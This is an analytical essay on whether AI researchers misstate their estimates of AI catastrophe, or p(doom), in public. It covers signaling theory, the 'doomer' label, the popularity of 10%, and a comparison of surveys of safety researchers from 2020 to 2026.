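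A researcher quoted in a newspaper addresses colleagues, funders and officials at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest with the first. Suppose that a funder rewards worried researchers, while machine-learning colleagues respect unworried ones. In private, every researcher would tell the funder he was worried and his colleagues that he was not, much like Kuran and Sunstein's graduate student with the toxic spill. In public, he has to tell both the same thing. If a worried researcher gains 3 from the funder and loses 1 among his colleagues by saying he is worried, and an unworried one gains 3 among colleagues and loses 1 with the funder by saying he is not, both will be candid. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

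It fails if both kinds of researcher care mostly about the same audience. Someone who would speak frankly to a safety team may be less frank when his employer's investors can hear him. Farrell and Gibbons give a similar example, in which a referee may write a less honest letter if the candidate will read it. Public estimates can therefore be more or less trustworthy than private ones.

### Whether to drop the expression

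Before 2023, the term "p(doom)" worked a little like a shibboleth, since few people knew it unless they had spent time on LessWrong or with its readers. Anyone can now learn it from a newspaper. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has a public p(doom) of 0%, so having an answer no longer shows which side someone is on, though the answer itself may.

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* is the fullest case that the expression still marks a subculture and harms it. Besides the complaint about vagueness, the argument has these steps:

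1. Most people find explicit probabilities strange. They also find it strange to worry that AI will kill everyone, and when they hear the two together they reject both.
2. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while keeping their probability estimates mostly to academic settings.
3. The expression has become a shibboleth. Worried people celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and their opponents answer with easy insults such as "doomer".
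4. Many people now use a high p(doom) to show that they belong or to start a conversation, which spoils honest discussion of how large the risk is.
5. Once outsiders see a single group, they can dismiss all of it as soon as one member argues badly.

King concludes that people should name the exact event when talking to someone who understands probability, and otherwise say in ordinary words that AI is risky.

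He calls all this complete speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. Step 4 matters most for whether people misstate their estimates, but his only example of it is a joke he had seen online, that people with too low a p(doom) could no longer join the "cuddle pile" of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time). The joke suggests that some people had noticed the pressure, or at least thought others would recognise it, but it doesn't show that anyone raised their number.

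Readers also disputed the advice. One argued that opponents can answer "it's risky" by saying that every technology is risky and we are still alive, which is hard to rebut without mentioning probabilities. King replied that the opponent would then have brought up probability first. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader said many people had dismissed the field's older case for preventing extinction as a kind of mathematical blackmail, because it let even a minuscule probability justify unlimited spending. He thought that emphasizing that the probability was not minuscule had changed this. King agreed, but thought an average person would respond better to "bad things are likely" than to "bad things are 50% likely".

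The most important objection came from a commenter who said that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone is a thousand times stronger as a shibboleth than the expression, and much easier to mock. On this view, someone who says "AI may well kill us all" announces his membership without using any jargon. King disagreed, though he said he wasn't sure exactly why. He suspected that most people choose positions based on tribal signals rather than ideas. His examples included Republicans who accept drug legalisation when someone presents it in right-wing terms, people who hate talk of eugenics but will seriously discuss embryo selection, and people who reject the label "effective altruist" but try to give to effective charities. Another reader replied that this was true of them, because they associate the movement with atheism but still want to slow down AI.

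Neither King nor the commenter who objected tested this, but an experiment could. One group of readers would see a scientist quoted as having a p(doom) of 20%, a second would see the same scientist give a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, and a third would see him call AI dangerous. If King is right, the scientist should lose the most respect in the first group, and researchers could escape much of the pressure by changing their wording. If the commenter is right, the first two quotes should hurt his reputation about equally, and a researcher could protect himself only by changing what he claims.

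Another LessWrong contributor worries about how p(doom) spreads among people who already take it seriously. He says news about AI safety spreads by gossip, which leaves out most of the detail. A researcher may explain carefully why an experiment changed her mind, but others just repeat that her p(doom) went up. The change then becomes part of what the group believes about itself, without the reasons behind it. He would rather people repeat specific findings, such as that training a model on insecure code seems to strengthen many kinds of bad behaviour together, because even someone who merely copies such a claim learns something useful. He suggests that less than 5% of conversations should be about p(doom), though he admits he made that figure up.

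A reader replied that he would act very differently if his own p(doom) were below 20%, and that he can quickly infer from someone's number which parts of the argument they are likely to be missing. The number may be a good way to begin a conversation, but people who remember only the number are in the position of the later speakers in an informational cascade, who know what others concluded but not why.

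### The label "doomer"

People who state a high number also risk being labelled for it. *O.K., Doomer* (Marantz, 2024) is a New Yorker article about the researcher Katja Grace and her friends in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its headline plays on "OK boomer", a phrase younger people use to dismiss older ones. Over dinner at Grace's apartment, one guest put his p(doom) well above 80%. The others were wary of committing to a number and deferred to Grace, who said she was so confused that she could only narrow hers down to between 10 and 90%. Their caution may have been shyness or honest uncertainty, but they do not seem to have been competing to sound the most worried.

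In a LessWrong post, one writer objects to the word "doomer" because it turns a belief, which evidence can change, into an identity. He draws on the programmer Paul Graham's view that people cannot argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. He also objects that outsiders often use the word as an insult and that nobody agrees on what it means. He had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but found at a party that other people drew the line differently. He tentatively suggests "AI pessimist" instead.

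Several readers rejected the proposed substitute for "doomer". One pointed out that Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, well-known critics of the AI industry, are pessimistic about AI but harshly critical of predictions of doom. Another complained that Yudkowsky had disowned the name "AI safety" and proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few people adopted, so critics had to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one. "Doomer" isn't always hostile. A commenter reported that people at Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, and at the funder Open Philanthropy used it just to refer to a cluster of views. Liron Shapira put "AI Doomer" in the title of his own debate with Vitalik Buterin.

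A label with a cut-off, such as "doomer", could distort the estimates people state near that cut-off. If everyone agreed that the label applied at 80% and above, a researcher who believed 82% could avoid it by saying 78%, which would hardly mislead anyone. But people disagree about the cut-off, so a researcher who dislikes the label has to stay well below every likely cut-off, and may say 40%. This is conjecture, and people who are proud of the label would have the opposite incentive.

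### Four numbers before four audiences

The table below guesses how four audiences might hear the same answers from a researcher they do not know.

| Audience | 1% | 10% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning conference | A sensible colleague | Worried but reasonable | One of the safety people | A crank or a campaigner |
| Safety office | Unusually hopeful, and owes an explanation | On the hopeful side | Unremarkable | A fatalist, though perhaps a respected one |
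| Newspaper | Not a story | A story if the speaker works at an AI company | A headline | A headline with a joke in it |
| Legislature | A reason to wait | A reason to hold a hearing | A reason to ask why the work is legal | Too extreme to act on |

If these guesses are roughly right, a researcher who wants to please the conference should say 1%, and one who wants to please the safety office should say more. Saying 10% would do little harm in either place. The reaction also depends on who is speaking. The safety office would be very surprised to hear 1% from Yudkowsky, who is known for much higher estimates.

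Marantz recalls that effective altruist conferences used to be a place to discuss AI risk without being laughed at, which implies that people elsewhere did laugh. This had changed by December 2025, when Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* summarised a report by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Many of the scientists there spoke in grand terms about the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Reisner criticised them for overlooking more mundane harms, and described the problems that dominate public conversation about AI as imagined. A researcher could therefore raise the subject at NeurIPS without seeming eccentric to everyone, although an outside journalist might still think he was fantasising. Neither account shows how an audience there would react to a stated probability of catastrophe of 10% rather than 50%, which may depend on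 how well its members know the concepts safety researchers use.

People can belong to the AI safety community without giving a high probability of catastrophe. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who founded effective altruism, have public estimates of 10% and 1 to 10%, respectively. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives at most 10%. All three are accepted members of the community. But they are famous, and a new employee who gave the same estimates might have to defend them more often.

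For newspapers, the headlines are evidence. In September 2026 CNBC put a researcher's figure of more than 10% for the death of all humans in a headline. In April 2024 TechRadar reported Yampolskiy's near-certainty that AI will end humanity and told its readers "don't worry, Elon Musk disagrees". The row for legislatures is entirely conjecture. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has given about 15%, so at least one senior official has felt able to state such a number, but she was a regulator, not a legislator. A lawmaker could also take even the lowest figure quite differently, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

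### Is 10% the respectable answer?

A common estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is 10%. Of 37 prominent people with public estimates by early October 2026, 11 gave that number, either as a single figure or as one end of a range. The podcast host Lex Fridman says 10%, the statistician Nate Silver 5 to 10%, and Elon Musk roughly 10 to 30%. Language models' estimates also tend to cluster around 10%.

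In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, came close to making 10% a rule. He wrote that, if somebody develops transformative AI very soon, he did not have much sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was criticising overconfidence, and his range allows nearly every view. But a reader who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy could have taken 10% as the lowest answer a serious person gives.

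The 10% figure is also convenient for people whose own estimates are higher or lower. At her dinner, Grace called a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptably high. Bengio has said that he used to compare AI risk to an asteroid strike, with a probability of a fraction of a fraction of a percent, until ChatGPT made him wonder what would follow if the chance were 10%. If 10% already justifies a large research programme and strict laws, a researcher who believes 40% can say 10% and sound calmer without weakening his case for them much. A sceptic who believes 2% but wants to appear open-minded can also say 10%. A convention of saying 10% could therefore attract people from both sides.

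Such a convention could last by confirming itself, as the employer's beliefs do in Spence's signaling model. Suppose listeners expect serious but level-headed people to say about 10%. Speakers who want that reputation say 10%, and since many of them really are serious and level-headed, listeners see their expectation confirmed. The same would have happened if everyone had started out expecting 5% or 20%, so the convention's survival would not be evidence of how large the risk is.

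A simpler explanation is that 10 is a round number. People who think a recession or a house fire is unlikely but far from impossible may well say "one in ten" without trying to impress anyone. The collected estimates also cover different events and periods, and the list favours famous people who chose to answer. We can't tell from a count of 11 out of 37 whether people are following a social convention or just rounding.

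Three comparisons would provide better evidence. Researchers could ask the same people about other rare disasters, such as a nuclear war, and see whether 10% is a more common answer for AI. They could also ask a random half of a group about extinction by 2050 and the other half about any permanent catastrophe this century. Honest answers about extinction by 2050 should be lower on average, so if both halves mostly say 10%, the respondents are probably giving a familiar number. A survey alone would not show whether they do so from laziness or for approval. Researchers could also show readers the same interview with only the percentage changed and ask how serious and how extreme the speaker seems. If 10% is the respectable answer, someone who says 2% should seem noticeably less serious than someone who says 10%, and someone who says 40% should seem noticeably more extreme.

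### A badge that is also a belief

People who state a p(doom) may sincerely believe it, even if the number is an excellent marker of membership. A geologist who says that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old shows that she is not a young-Earth creationist, and she would lose her colleagues' respect if she said 6,000 years, but she also has excellent evidence for her claim. Similarly, an applicant in Spence's model can get an education without thinking of it as a signal.

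We should expect people who work on AI safety to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than other people do, even if nobody adjusts their estimate to fit in. Someone who comes to believe that AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason to change jobs and look for others who are trying to prevent it, while someone who thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to join them.

When a number wins approval in some circle, similar answers from many of its members are weaker evidence, because some might have said the same whatever they believed. How much weaker depends on how many would answer differently if approval were not at stake, and whether their answers would be higher or lower. The approval alone is no reason to call a particular speaker insincere or their reasoning poor.

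## Do people state lower numbers than they believe?

A researcher who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% may say 10% in public for fear of sounding like a crank. If many researchers do this, anyone who relies on published estimates will underestimate how worried the field is. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this in the spring of 2021. Two surveys of safety researchers from about that time provide limited evidence.

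### An accusation of low-balling

The argument began in response to Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave a probability of about 5% that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought 5% was far too low. He worried that effective altruists had a record of "low-balling" the danger in public, though he said it was hard for him to judge whether Carlsmith had done so.

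Bensinger gave three examples. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, without saying how high his estimate might go. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10%. In 2019 the wording of a draft essay by Paul Christiano led journalists to conclude that he thought a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely.

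The numbers in these examples may all have been sincere. Karnofsky was writing about when powerful AI would arrive, and he gave a minimum because it was easier to defend and enough for his argument, though readers may well have remembered it as his estimate. The complaint about 80,000 Hours depended on what other experts believed. Bensinger had claimed in 2017, after some private correspondence, that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the probability of a permanent, drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems above 10%. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had published a range that excluded most of the specialists' estimates without telling its readers.

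The next day Bensinger described a pattern he thought he had seen in a fair number of effective altruists. They start with an estimate such as 25% or 70%, worry that they will "look like a crackpot" if they say it, and try to justify something between 1 and 10%. They can then say that disaster is unlikely but would be terrible, which sounds more moderate than saying it is likely.

Fear of ridicule may lower a person's private estimate as well as his stated one. Someone who looks for reasons to say 5% may find some that convince him. This isn't quite falsification, because he now believes the number he states, so neither a secret ballot nor asking him what he really thinks would reveal the distortion.

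### Why worried people might keep quiet

Bensinger later listed several reasons why optimists in the safety community might be more willing than pessimists to publish a number.

Someone who calls a strange new danger unlikely but worth some concern sounds like a sober, scientific sceptic, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. This puts pressure on people to state low numbers. Bensinger thought the same pressure had led many scientists and institutions to understate the danger of COVID in January and February 2020.

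Pessimists may also be afraid of causing a panic. Frightened governments might pass badly designed laws or race to build AI before their rivals, so the higher a researcher's estimate, the more harm he may expect from publishing it. Even a researcher who expects no panic may fear that others will accuse him of trying to start one. An anonymous survey would protect him from that accusation. But an alarming average can frighten people whoever contributed to it, so anonymity would not remove the fear of a panic unless he thinks one answer among many makes no difference.

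Unusual views also take work to defend, as Kuran and Sunstein had noted. Bensinger thought a high estimate counts as unusual because most intellectuals assume by default that the world will carry on much as it is. A researcher who welcomes criticism may still not want to spend a week answering it.

Early optimists could also have set a precedent by accident. Few people had published estimates by 2021. If the first person to publish one was an optimist, this may have encouraged other optimists to publish theirs and discouraged pessimists from doing so. Each new low estimate would then have made a high one look stranger.

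Bensinger's last reason, which has nothing to do with reputation, is that people who think the world is generally competent tend to be optimistic about both AI and public debate. They therefore expect publishing their estimates to do more good than harm.

Most of these reasons explain why people stay silent, not why they would state a false number. Silence can distort the average of public estimates just as much. In the earlier example of conformity, the five people's private estimates averaged 30%. If the two most worried say nothing and the other three state their estimates honestly, the public average is about 12%.

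### What people report about themselves

Bensinger said he expected anonymous answers to be higher mainly because of the impression he had formed from talking to people at various organisations over the years, rather than because of these arguments. Outsiders can't check that impression, nor can they check what Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, has claimed about the private fears of AI executives.

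Another forum member noticed after two conversations that he had unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual for transformative AI arriving within ten years. In both cases, he had expected high numbers to put off the person he was talking to. He thought that estimates naturally vary from one occasion to the next, but that a strong trend in one direction was a sign of bias.

The same person recalled feeling uneasy when he answered a survey of safety researchers in August 2020. He gave his real numbers, but he worried they would make him or the community look weird, because he was giving 65% to things that he expected many reputable effective altruists to give only 10%.

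So he reports shading his views once, unintentionally and about timelines rather than doom, and resisting the pressure once. The unintentional case shows how someone could understate their view without deciding to. Carlsmith wrote that his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Someone with an estimate that unstable could say 2% to a sceptic and 9% to a colleague, and believe each number when he said it.

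### Honest routes to a low number

People who gave low numbers in 2021 also had arguments for them. Bensinger had written that a 5% chance of disaster is no less extreme a claim than a 95% chance, since both are very confident. Christiano disagreed. He wrote that without a special argument, we should consider it very unlikely that humans will build an AI that outwits them and permanently takes away their power, because most events that specific don't happen. He said we then have to ask how likely the argument is to be right, and that the argument for AI catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together.

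Bensinger also asked what else we would expect to see if doom were likely. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that people would be much worse at cooperating. For example, there would have been a nuclear war some time after the Second World War, and airplanes would crash a lot more. People can dispute how much this tells us about AI, but someone could honestly reach a low estimate by reasoning this way.

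The method of calculation can also lower an estimate. Carlsmith broke his scenario into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 60% each give less than 5%, so slightly lower probabilities at every step make the result much lower. Bensinger suspected what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith replied that an estimate made without such steps can hide how many separate things must go wrong. Another commenter pointed out that good forecasters often break questions down like this. If Bensinger was right, Carlsmith's 5% was too low because of a mistake in reasoning that he would have made even without social pressure.

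Carlsmith agreed that people might give low numbers to avoid looking alarmist, but thought they might also give high ones to err on the side of caution. He said he had tried to do neither.

Ryan Carey, another commenter, divided the estimates into a "3% camp" and a "30% camp". He suggested that people in the 3% camp were protecting the credibility of a name, a brand or a field, while those in the 30% camp had chosen safety work because they were severely worried. The first bias would lower estimates and the second would raise them. But his 3% camp includes a 2008 survey whose respondents were anonymous, so they at least were not protecting their own names.

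### Two surveys of safety researchers

Shah doubted that 80% of safety researchers would give a probability above 10%, and offered to bet on it. To check, Bensinger sent two questions in May 2021 to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. Before publishing the results, he set out his method in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* (2021) and invited readers to guess the answers.

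Both questions were about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the research question, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical safety research. In the misalignment question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The mean answer was about 30% to the research question and about 40% to the misalignment question, with medians of 20% and 30%.

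Bensinger had been too confident. On the research question, which matched his claim more closely, only 11 of the 19 researchers (58%) who named one of his five organisations gave more than 10%. He acknowledged his overconfidence when he published the results, and suggested that views in the field had probably shifted since 2017. Still, a majority gave a number above the top of the range published by 80,000 Hours, though that range covered only the next hundred years and the research question had no deadline.

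Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) reported on a similar group a week later in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, but they had collected their answers in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers, and 75 responded. Their published report covers which kinds of catastrophe are most likely if AI causes one, but omits the overall probability of a catastrophe. Sam Clarke reported in a comment on Bensinger's results that respondents gave a mean probability of 23% and a median of 10% to an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time.

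| | Clarke and colleagues | Bensinger, misalignment question |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | August 2020 | May 2021 |
| Answers | 75 of 135 invited | 44 of about 117 invited |
| What counts | Any existential catastrophe due to AI, including through war and misuse | A drastic loss of value because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted |
| Mean | 23% | about 40% |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| How people answered | Chose from a list of 33 probabilities | Wrote in a number |
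| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

The figure from Clarke and colleagues was lower by 17 points at the mean and 20 at the median. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, it should have been higher, because misalignment is only one of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

### Why the answers differed

MIRI's staff are much more pessimistic than most other safety researchers, and they made up a larger share of respondents in Bensinger's survey than in the earlier one. The five who named MIRI as their employer gave a mean of 80% on the misalignment question. Without them, the mean falls to about 35%, which closes less than a third of the gap with the earlier survey. Another 17 respondents named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too. Their mean was about 45%. If we leave them out as well, the remaining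 22 have a mean of 28%, fairly close to the earlier survey's 23%. But their median, which a few very high answers would affect much less than the mean, is 26%, still far above the earlier survey's 10%.

The wording of the question may matter more. On the research question, those same 22 people gave a median of 10% and a mean of about 19%. The same surveyor asked them both questions in the same sitting, yet their medians differed by 16 points, which is also the gap that remains between their 26% and the 10% that Clarke reported. Respondents to the 2020 survey were just as sensitive to the question, with a median of 5% for a catastrophe within 50 years, 10% for one at any time, and 25% for one if longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists did no further work on AI safety and governance.

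Some people also read the misalignment question more broadly than Bensinger intended. One answered 50% but counted futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and would have said something more like 15% on a narrower reading. Another answered 96% but would have said 85% if "unintended" excluded disasters that the deployers hadn't cared about. By contrast, Clarke thought some of his respondents might have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, which would have lowered their answers. He added that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more probable than "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases are meant to describe much the same thing.

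The list of answer options could well have lowered some answers. Clarke and colleagues offered fourteen probabilities below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two above 90% (95% and 100%). Bensinger argued that so many low options lead respondents to think low answers are normal. On his screen, he also had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much. But the middle option was 20%, twice the median answer, so people did not just pick the middle, and anyone who did would have raised the median. Each survey used the same format for every respondent, so we can't measure the list's effect.

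Bensinger's own views may have pushed the answers to his survey upwards. He was known to think the risk high, he worked at MIRI, and some respondents had probably read his forum comments, including his claim about what 80% of them believed. He warned that they might have anchored on that discussion or been subject to a social desirability effect, the tendency to give answers one expects the questioner to approve of. He removed names from the answers before publishing them, so he knew who at least some of the respondents were. A researcher who wanted his respect had a reason to state a higher number than they believed, the opposite of what Bensinger thought people did in public. His colleagues don't seem to have been much more likely than others to respond, though. MIRI supplied 15% of the people he invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

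The surveys also went to people at different organisations. Both went to MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Bensinger also surveyed OpenAI, people who had recently left it, and DeepMind, though nobody named DeepMind as their employer. Clarke and colleagues also surveyed eight other organisations and some independent researchers, many of whom were probably less focused on advanced AI. Including OpenAI does not explain the higher mean in Bensinger's survey, since OpenAI staff averaged 21% on the misalignment question. Bensinger had expected the other differences in who received the surveys to matter more than MIRI did, and they may have, but nobody has published the answers in enough detail to check.

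Finally, most of the people Bensinger invited did not answer, and neither did 44% of those invited to the earlier survey. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that in older surveys of AI experts, people who thought the whole issue was stupid may not have bothered to reply. Nonresponse could also skew surveys of safety researchers, but it is hard to say in which direction, because pessimists may be keener to be counted or may despair of surveys.

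None of these explanations requires anyone to have understated a belief. They can all be true together, and several could each account for most of the gap.

### Public numbers against anonymous ones

If fear of looking like a crank lowers public estimates, people should give lower numbers under their own names than anonymously. Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates, compared fourteen of them with Bensinger's results. He judged ten notably lower than Bensinger's and only two clearly higher. He warned that the estimates covered different events and periods, but the pattern is roughly what Bensinger's hypothesis predicts.

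Aird then pointed out that three earlier surveys had also been anonymous, yet all three had produced notably lower numbers than Bensinger's. The 2008 survey had a median of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, and a survey of machine-learning researchers published in 2017 also had a median of 5%. The third was the August 2020 survey in which the uneasy respondent had given 65%. If anonymity frees people to state high numbers, it should have done so in these surveys too. Aird thought one could defend the hypothesis by calling the low results noise, but that this would be making excuses after the fact.

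The objection is good, but the three surveys support it less than they seem to. The 2008 respondents answered a narrow question more than a decade earlier, and the machine-learning researchers were a different population with different views. The uneasy respondent made both points himself. The remaining survey, from 2020, appears to be the one Clarke and colleagues ran. If so, it can't be both the survey set against Bensinger's and independent support for the objection.

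That one survey is still evidence against large understatement. Its anonymous respondents gave a median of 5% for an existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years, or by August 2070. Carlsmith, writing under his own name, gave about 5% by 2070 for misaligned, power-seeking AI alone. The median anonymous researcher was thus no more worried than he was, even though the survey question also covered war and misuse. Similarly, the anonymous median with no deadline was 10%, the same as Toby Ord's public estimate for the next hundred years alone. These are only two public estimates, by people who may have been unusually candid. But if people commonly believed 40% and said 10%, the anonymous median should have been well above 10%.

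The mean of the anonymous answers, however, was 23%. Since half of the answers were 10% or lower, the other half must have averaged at least 36%. Many researchers in 2020 therefore gave anonymous estimates far above anything Ord or Carlsmith had published. If few of them had said so in public, the silence that Bensinger described was real, even if the people who did speak were stating their true beliefs. Checking this would require knowing how many of the respondents with high estimates had ever published a number.

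Defenders of the hypothesis can also argue that anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure. The uneasy respondent worried about the community's image as well as his own, and his answer would affect the published average even if nobody knew it was his. This is a fair point, but if people understate their probabilities even in anonymous surveys, low answers in those surveys no longer count against the hypothesis, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would.

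The guesses that readers made in advance are a better argument for Bensinger's side. Aird knew the public estimates well, and he expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the research question. The actual figures were 30% and 20%. Part of his error was about MIRI, but he also expected a mean of 7% and a median of 5% from everyone else, and the people who named other employers gave 19% and 10%. Another reader put his own probability at 20%, which was the actual median, but had predicted a median of only 10%. Afterwards he couldn't remember why he had expected other people to be less worried. We would see this pattern if worried people had been keeping quiet and had misled one another, like the East Europeans in Kuran's account of 1989, or if Bensinger's question and reputation had pushed the answers up.

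*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that people also understate the risk through the tone they use to discuss AI. It says that about half of machine-learning researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance that their work would end in existential catastrophe, but that these researchers show much less concern in public. A commenter doubted that the survey data supported this claim. People can also sound calm about a number they sincerely give, because they defer to calmer colleagues or have never thought hard about what a 10% chance of catastrophe would mean.

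The two surveys show that estimates of 10% or more were common among safety researchers in 2020 and 2021, and that high estimates were not limited to MIRI. They cannot be used to determine how far anyone's public estimate differed from their private one, because neither collected both from the same people. The gap between the two surveys' results doesn't measure that difference either, since both sets of answers were published without names.

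In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, but these figures cover only the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers. If worried people are afraid of how their numbers will look, those who refused should have given higher estimates on average than those who agreed. The organisers could check this by comparing the two groups' averages, without revealing anyone's answer, though a small difference would mean little in a group of this size.

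## Do people state higher numbers than they believe?

A researcher who says 10% because he fears ridicule from outsiders may face the opposite pressure at work. If he works for a safety non-profit, most of the people who decide his salary and next grant are worried about AI themselves, and they may ask why his number is so low. Some critics believe that the safety community rewards alarm with status, jobs and money, and that people therefore raise their numbers or keep quiet about their doubts.

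A community's stated probabilities can also be too high when every member is sincere. Suppose members state 40% on average, while an impartial judge of all the evidence would say 15%. Some members may be falsifying, saying 40% to please their colleagues when they believe 15%. But it may also be that people who believe 15% never join, or soon leave, so only worried people remain. Or members may believe 40% because they have spent years looking for reasons to worry and far less time looking for reasons not to. A secret ballot would lower the average only if some members were falsifying.

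### Who rewards alarm?

In 2019 LessWrong readers argued about whether people were exaggerating how soon powerful AI would arrive. One commenter thought non-profits and universities had even more reason than companies to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell advice, and people need advice about technologies with great risks. Another objected that someone could write an equally convincing essay showing a bias towards late arrival dates, or towards either American political party. A third reported that AI researchers considered late dates the respectable view, since many feared losing their funding if the hype collapsed. Six years later, one participant wrote that the people who talked AI up in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, whatever their incentives.

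Two researchers who published a critique of the methods used to study existential risk wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Part of the dispute was about whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum have also said they kept quiet about particular issues because they feared losing money or access. One group of critics who made this complaint conceded that they could name few suppressed critiques, and said this was because suppressed critiques never appear. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means nobody can count the cases. These disputes were about methods and institutions, so they show that people were afraid to disagree with funders, but they don't show that anyone stated a higher probability of catastrophe than they believed.

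The community's largest funder has paid for disagreement at least once. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran an essay contest to find considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 submissions, and Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists six winning entries, which shared $225,000. When a reader asked about the choice of winners, Schukraft replied that it was unsurprising that they were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own view. He added that the essays had not changed the judges' views very much.

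A prize for outsiders is weak evidence about how an employee's doubts would affect her career. Still, the judges had put the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, anywhere from about 5% to about 50%, so someone who wanted to flatter them would have had trouble choosing a number. One forum commenter thought the funder's numbers were too low and blamed a conservatism that comes with prestigious, large-scale philanthropy.

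### A licence to ask for regulation

A campaigner for a pause in AI development has alleged on the Effective Altruism Forum that many people in the traditional safety community push their p(doom) estimates above 90% to give themselves permission to support restrictions on AI. She says these people are strong libertarians who consider technological progress good and government interference with it wrong, so they can support restrictions only if AI is uniquely dangerous. She thinks a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is enough to justify a pause, and that differences in p(doom) above this level rarely affect what people should do. She compares this to food hygiene. Any given sandwich from a dirty kitchen probably won't poison anyone, but few people think the government must prove that it will before inspecting the kitchen.

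On this account they have talked themselves into a high number, much as Bensinger thought others had talked themselves into a low one.

A commenter who had spent several years in the community, outside the San Francisco Bay Area, said the description did not match his experience. He often heard people say that even a 1, 5 or 10% risk justifies taking AI very seriously. He could not remember anyone arguing on libertarian grounds that a risk of 10 to 25% would not be worth addressing, and he found no example in a few minutes of searching, though he admitted that such a claim is hard to search for. The campaigner replied that a wider definition of the community would include more people with low estimates, and that many people assume, without saying so, that only extinction could justify intervention. The commenter answered that his impression also held for the people he considered central,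 and asked for examples. They ended up disagreeing about the meaning of a single essay by a prominent LessWrong writer.

The commenter has the stronger argument. The researcher Katja Grace considered even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and anyone who agrees with her has no need to say 90%. The accusation also applies only to the highest estimates. Comparing libertarian safety researchers with colleagues who are comfortable with regulation could test it. If the accusation is true, the libertarians should give higher estimates.

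The campaigner's account of her own estimate is more useful evidence. In 2023 she put the probability of the worst outcomes at 20 to 40%. Her estimate later rose to something like 60%, partly because of progress in AI and political events, but mainly because she had felt scared and powerless every day. She suspected that the same had happened to people who had been frightened for longer. Fear had changed her private estimate without any audience asking for a higher number, so she would have given the same answer in a secret ballot.

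### How worried people end up in the same room

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a poll held before and after a lecture at Harvard in March 2026. The answers from before the lecture show how high the estimates can be in a group that nobody has yet tried to persuade. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author with Yudkowsky of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

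Attendees answered anonymously on their phones. The main question was how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. About 180 people came, and the answers of 89 could be matched across both polls.

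| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Share answering 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |

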